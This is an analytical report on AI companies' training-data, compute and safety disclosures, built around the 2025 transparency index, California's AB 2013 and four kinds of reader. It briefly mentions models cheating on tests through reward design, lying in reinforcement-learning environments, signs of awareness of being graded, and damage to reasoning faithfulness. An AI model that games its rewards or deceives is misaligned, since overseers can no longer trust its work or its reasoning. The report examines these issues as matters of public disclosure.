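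Among other disclosures, Davies and Bearman recommend that developers test how faithful a model's reasoning is before and after post-training, and publish both results. A large fall in faithfulness would show that post-training had done damage, without revealing the tasks or rewards. Outsiders would still need access to both versions of the model to check the figures. There is some precedent for such access, since several developers shared internal models and raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for a pilot assessment in 2026.

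### What the transparency index asks about post-training

The 2025 index scores companies on whether they disclose which stages they used to train a model and what each stage was for. Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the 13 companies disclosed these facts, fewer than in the previous edition. OpenAI earned both points for GPT-4 in 2023 and neither for o3. The paper on deliberative alignment had been public for months, but it describes only one part of o3's safety training, not the whole sequence of training stages.

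These questions require little detail, so DeepSeek could score no higher on them for publishing its formulas, reward rules and failed attempts than for writing a short paragraph. Other questions cover post-training indirectly, such as those on human-written data, synthetic data and dependencies on other models. No question covers the share of compute spent on post-training or what the model was rewarded for.

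None of the 2025 indicators would have rewarded Google for reporting the accidental penalty. The closest one covers the purpose of each stage, but Google could answer it without mentioning the accident, and the affected run did not belong to a flagship model. If Google presents its monitoring of written reasoning as a safeguard, it might earn a point for publishing how well the monitoring works, whether or not it admits to a mistake.

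It would be better to ask companies whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, deliberately or by accident, and how they checked. They would have to explain how they checked because otherwise a company that never looked could answer "not to our knowledge" and earn the same point as one that had searched its training records. The index's rule on data workers' pay already has this fault.

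### Whether companies share safety methods more readily

It seems natural that companies would be more open about safety than about capabilities. A company that invents a better safety method loses little if a rival copies it, and an accident at one company can bring regulation on all of them. OpenAI's published account of o3 fits this view because it explains how the model learned its safety rules but not how it learned to do mathematics. Anthropic's constitution and the figures in Google's Argon report also fit this view.

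Companies are also becoming more willing to describe failures. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*) and published six reports with it. Davies and Bearman mention a later report in which OpenAI printed the models' original reasoning beside plain-language versions, presumably because the original was hard to follow.

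The index gives less support to the idea that companies freely share everything about safety. Seven of the 13 companies said which capabilities they had optimised during post-training, but only three reported how well their mitigations worked. A list of capabilities is much easier to produce than a test result, but if companies did share everything, more than three would have published evidence that their safeguards work.

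DeepSeek is a clear exception. It explained in detail how it trained the model's capabilities, including the formula and the number of steps, but said comparatively little about its safety guidelines. It had little commercial reason to hide the method, because it was giving away the weights and part of what it gained was a reputation for good research.

The two kinds of method are also hard to separate. The reward that teaches a model to fix software determines both how good it becomes at programming and how often it cheats on the tests. Davies and Bearman expect developers to be much less willing to disclose such causes than results, because the causes reveal commercially sensitive facts about training. Google's report avoided this problem by describing a small training run outside its products. A company that found the same behavior in its flagship model would have to reveal more about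 its rewards to explain it, and would have stronger reasons not to disclose it.

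## One set of disclosures, four readers: who can use what is published

Anthropic earned only 3 of the 34 upstream points in the 2025 index, yet its latest system cards are more than 200 pages long. Whether it publishes enough depends on the reader. An author may want to know if Anthropic trained on a particular book. A company may be choosing a model, a safety researcher may be looking for dangers, and an analyst may be tracking how much computing power goes into training.

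*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) borrows a test from financial reporting, under which information is "material" if leaving it out could influence the reader's decisions. The size of a training run is material to the analyst but nearly irrelevant to the company, which cares what the finished model can do.

The main sources for Anthropic's position are its 2025 index entry for Claude 4, the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the training data summary it posted under a California law, AB 2013. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the new card's section on training.

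| Reader | Question | Fact needed | Closest questions in the 2025 index | Anthropic's points | Do the documents answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Did Anthropic train on my book? | Titles, or data that anyone can search | Public datasets, licensed sources, replicability of the data | 0 of 3 | No, except for very recent books |
| Company | Will the model do our work at a reasonable price? | Test results, price, terms | Capabilities | 1 of 4 | Mostly |
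| Safety researcher | How dangerous is the model, and do its safeguards work? | Results and methods of safety tests | Risks, mitigations | 7 of 10 | Partly |
| Compute analyst | How much computation did training take? | Total FLOP | Compute of the final run and of the whole project | 0 of 2 | No |

### The author

Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that its public datasets and licensed sources were proprietary. It added that naming the licensed sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". Even if that is true, an author needs the names to find out whether a publisher has licensed their book to Anthropic.

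Even full marks on these questions might not have let an author tell whether a developer had trained on their work. Stanford's example of a good answer on public datasets is that the developer used only The Pile and Common Crawl. An author could search The Pile for a title because it is a fixed collection. Common Crawl is far larger, and finding a page there would not show that the developer had kept it after filtering.

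AB 2013 looks more promising, because it requires a summary of the data used to develop every generative AI system offered to Californians since January 2022. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, lists the 12 subjects the summary must cover. These subjects include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted material, and when the developer collected it.

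But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the term. Goodwin found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named a specific dataset. On copyright, Anthropic wrote that some of its public content may be subject to other people's rights, which any author could have guessed, and OpenAI wrote much the same. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works either.

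Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's summary falls short even of the law's modest demands. Anthropic put the size of its data at "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Johnston thinks Anthropic's figure is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. The upper end of that range would mean about a quadrillion tokens, but the lower end is believable, and even that error would make the figure useless as a measure of size.

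Books are a more serious gap. Johnston writes that in 2024 Anthropic set out to buy and scan large numbers of printed books, and that litigation revealed it had also downloaded pirated ones. The AB 2013 summary mentions neither. In a separate notice about personal data, Anthropic says that the third-party datasets it obtains may include "physical texts". An author who finds both documents learns that Anthropic may have trained on printed books, but not which ones. The notice also explains how people can ask about their personal data, but they can't use that procedure to find out whether Anthropic used a particular book.

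The most useful fact for the author is the knowledge cutoff in the system card. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1, so a book that first appeared in August 2026 is very unlikely to be in the training data. For anything older, the author has to rely on court records or guess. The author can also block Anthropic's crawler from a personal website, but this doesn't affect copies elsewhere or data Anthropic already has.

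Collection dates could help authors judge whether their work was collected, if companies reported the dates consistently. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California summary gives around 2018 as the start of its data collection. In its EU form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave about March 2013 as the start of its web crawling. The two dates may refer to different things, but for an author whose website closed in 2016, the California date would suggest that the site was not collected, while the EU date would suggest that it could have been.

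California may not be able to demand much more. xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law compels speech and that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and an appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that refusal in November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish still applied.

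Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detailed summaries would still leave out too much, because a list of contents does not explain why a developer chose them. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not disclose how their crawlers prioritise pages, and research on web crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr's objection matters most to someone studying bias in a model, while an author whose work may have been used for training would be satisfied with the list.

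### The company choosing a model

The company can decide a great deal from what Anthropic publishes, though little of the useful material is about training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With I and O as the millions of tokens going in and out, a job costs

8 × I + 40 × O dollars.

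A job with 2 million input tokens and half a million output tokens would therefore cost $36. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Claude Fable 5's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the same job would have cost $45 with that model. The article lists Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. None of these facts would help the company work out its bill.

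The 5.1 system card has about 40 pages of capability tests, including legal work, office tasks, medicine and programming. It states that the model produces only text and that quality varies by language. When Stanford CRFM asked what share of Claude 4's training data was in each language, Anthropic declined to say but pointed to its results on a multilingual test. It got no point, which was right under the standard. But a company that wants to answer customers in Polish would find a test result in Polish more useful than the percentage of Polish in the training data.

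Anthropic's low score on capabilities is therefore a poor guide for this reader. Two of the four questions are about whether outsiders can repeat the tests and how far the test questions overlap with the training data. The overlap does matter to a buyer, because a model may do well on questions it has already seen, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed it. But the buyer can avoid the problem by testing several models on its own documents, which no developer should have trained on.

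A buyer also needs to know what happens to the data it sends. OpenAI earned the index's point for its policy on keeping and deleting data, but Anthropic did not. A company with confidential files would care more about this point than about most of the other 99.

AB 2013 was partly meant for buyers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Jacqui Irwin, the bill's main sponsor, wanted people to be able to "compare competing systems and services". Buyers can hardly do this with the summaries, because Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same broad categories of data. Anthropic's summary is longer and better organised, but buyers can learn little from that about which company has the better data.

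### The safety researcher

Anthropic's system card is most useful to the safety researcher. About 125 of its pages cover dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, safeguards and the model's behaviour, compared with one page on training data and process. Some of the safety material is also about training, with one section on cheating and lying in reinforcement learning environments and another on whether the model showed awareness during training that something was grading it. The index's upstream questions cover neither subject.

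The index reflects some of this openness. Anthropic earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for mitigations. No company let outsiders reproduce its tests of mitigations, so none earned all five mitigation points. Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM each earned the other four, which must include the point for reporting how well their mitigations worked.

Outsiders can use this material to dispute Anthropic's conclusions. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its threshold for dangerously fast automated research, partly because the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. When Anthropic reached the same decision about version 5.2, Mowshowitz objected, citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Readers can judge his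 argument because Anthropic published the threshold.

Researchers have less information for judging biological weapons risk. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that version 5.2 stayed below the company's second threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what test result would have crossed it. Researchers can see scores rise from one model to the next without knowing how close those scores are to the level at which Anthropic would act.

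The researcher also can't repeat much of the work. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and for some of the biological tests it used an early version of the model without safeguards, because the finished one tended to refuse. It gives such versions to some of its external evaluators, but other researchers have to use the public model or apply for access to Mythos. They can check how the released model behaves, but can't find out which part of its training caused it to behave that way.

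Tests before release do not show what happens afterwards. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes guidance for AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 organisations report the effects of their models. The leading organisations had made significant progress on publishing how people use their models, but only moderate progress on reporting incidents and misuse. The rest of the field had done less. The report found that the public still does not know how common serious incidents are. It also warns that companies and recent laws increasingly favour sharing information in private, which may help regulators and competing laboratories but does not help independent researchers.

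### The compute analyst

Anthropic discloses almost nothing that the analyst can use. It earned none of the nine compute points in the 2025 index, and the training section of the 5.1 card gives no FLOP total, number of chips or training time. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that it works with both Google and Amazon, but called the division between them confidential. The analyst therefore can't tell what kind of chip Anthropic used for a given model.

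*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) explains why the missing number matters. AI can improve because companies use more computation or because researchers find better methods. Growth in computation depends on chip factories, data centres and power lines, which take years to build. Better methods have no such limit, so if they cause most of the progress, AI could advance much faster. The piece summarises an article that Ritchie and her colleagues published on Our World in Data, a site that explains global trends with charts.

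The argument can be put as a simple equation. Let E be how many times more computation the old methods would need to match a new model. Then

E = C × A,

where C is the actual growth in training compute and A is the gain from better methods. Suppose E is 100 and outsiders estimate that compute grew tenfold. Better methods would then account for the other factor of ten. But Ritchie writes that outside estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. If the estimate for the new model were that far out in either direction, C could be anything from 0.33 to 300, and A anything from 300 to 0.33. The estimate would then be compatible with better methods causing all of the progress or none of it.

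Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* uses different colours for compute totals that developers reported and those that Epoch AI estimated. Ritchie notes that half of the models, mostly frontier ones, are missing because nobody could produce even a rough estimate. No developer has directly reported the compute for any of the leading models on her timeline.

Ritchie asks companies to start with this number because they already have it and could publish it the same day. She quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September 2026 that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

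One reader replied to her article that companies would count FLOP in different ways. That is a fair worry, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, has published guidance on measuring training compute. The index's example answer refers to this guidance, and a company could follow it or explain how its own method differs.

Competition is a better reason for secrecy, but a compute total alone reveals less than Google's argument implies. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D (where C is now the total FLOP), a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have used 500 billion active parameters and 200 trillion tokens, or 2 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. A rival would learn how much computation Anthropic used, but not how Anthropic divided it between model size and data.

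The total compute for the final run would not fully answer Ritchie's question either, because companies find better methods partly by running experiments, which also take compute. To separate the two causes of progress, the analyst would also need the whole project's compute, which only IBM and Writer disclosed in 2025.

### How each reader would rank the companies

The index's topic scores can produce a separate ranking for each reader. The table uses these topics:

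- for the author, data acquisition and data properties (17 points)
- for the company, capabilities, release, acceptable use policy and downstream mitigations, meaning safeguards in products that use the model (22 points)
- for the safety researcher, risks and model mitigations (10 points)
- for the analyst, compute (9 points).

Each cell gives the rank, with the points in brackets, and an equals sign marks a tie.

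| Company | Author | Company choosing a model | Safety researcher | Compute analyst | Whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 (17) | 1 (20) | 1 (9) | 1= (9) | 1 (95) |
| Writer | 3 (9) | 3 (18) | 6 (4) | 1= (9) | 2 (72) |
| AI21 Labs | 2 (11) | 2 (19) | 4 (6) | 4= (2) | 3 (66) |
| Anthropic | 6= (3) | 4= (17) | 2= (7) | 10= (0) | 4 (46) |
| Google | 5 (4) | 4= (17) | 7 (3) | 6= (1) | 5 (41) |
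| Amazon | 9 (2) | 4= (17) | 5 (5) | 6= (1) | 6 (39) |
| OpenAI | 10 (1) | 7 (14) | 2= (7) | 10= (0) | 7 (35) |
| DeepSeek | 6= (3) | 11= (10) | 8 (2) | 3 (4) | 8 (32) |
| Meta | 4 (5) | 8= (12) | 9= (1) | 4= (2) | 9 (31) |
| Alibaba | 6= (3) | 8= (12) | 11= (0) | 6= (1) | 10 (26) |
| Mistral | 11= (0) | 10 (11) | 9= (1) | 10= (0) | 11 (18) |
| Midjourney | 11= (0) | 11= (10) | 11= (0) | 10= (0) | 12= (14) |
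| xAI | 11= (0) | 11= (10) | 11= (0) | 6= (1) | 12= (14) |

IBM comes first in every column, so the total correctly identifies the most open company for all four readers. The total is much less reliable for ranking the other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for second place for the safety researcher but tie for last for the analyst. DeepSeek comes third for the analyst but ties for last for the company choosing a model.

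Without IBM, the correlation between the safety researcher's scores and the analyst's is only 0.04. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that one reader's scores are almost no help in predicting the other's. The author's and the buying company's scores correlate at 0.70, so a single ranking would suit those two readers fairly well. Twelve companies are too few for exact conclusions, and a different choice of topics would change some ranks, especially for the buying company.

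Even these narrower scores can mislead. Anthropic has three points in the author's column, but none of them shows whether Anthropic used a particular book. Alibaba and Google each have one compute point, for naming their provider. But the analyst can estimate pretraining compute for Qwen 3, because Alibaba also released its weights and number of training tokens, and can't do so for Gemini 2.5.

### The case for one general index

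Separate indexes would serve each reader better if someone could afford to run them. The Open Data Institute has tried a narrower index that covers only data and is meant to be useful to its readers. It assessed 22 models and rated the quality of the providers' information as high for five, medium for six and low for eleven. This index would help the author more than Stanford's total does, but the analyst and the safety researcher would each need another.

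Each new index would also mean another questionnaire, and most of the companies that Stanford's team approached in 2025 did not fill in the existing one. With four questionnaires, companies could choose the one that suited them. Anthropic and OpenAI would have good reason to answer the safety researcher's questions and ignore the analyst's. A general index shows customers and journalists both companies' zeros for compute beside their high marks for safety.

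A general index is also quick to read. The 2025 edition reduces 1,300 answers to 13 totals, which a reader can take in within a minute. Anthropic's system card alone would take days to read, and its headings do not match those in OpenAI's. Partnership on AI found a similar problem with environmental figures, which companies report in different ways. Allison-Hope and Wallace include comparability among the standards that AI companies should adopt from financial reporting, although they doubt that a single report can satisfy every reader.

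They also ask for methods that stay consistent from year to year. The index has done less well on this, because its team rewrote most of the questions for 2025. A draft by Partnership on AI takes another approach and recommends what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and sustainability reports. These reports come out on a fixed annual schedule, but their main readers are investors, who rarely need to know whether a model was trained on a particular book.

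Since all four rankings come from the same 100 questions, the index's team could serve different readers without collecting new data. It already publishes the score and evidence for every question, along with a chart of the main topics. It could add a ranking for each kind of reader beside the total and explain which questions each ranking counts. Companies would probably still advertise whichever rank made them look best, as AI21 did with its total in 2024, but customers could look up the ranking most relevant to them.
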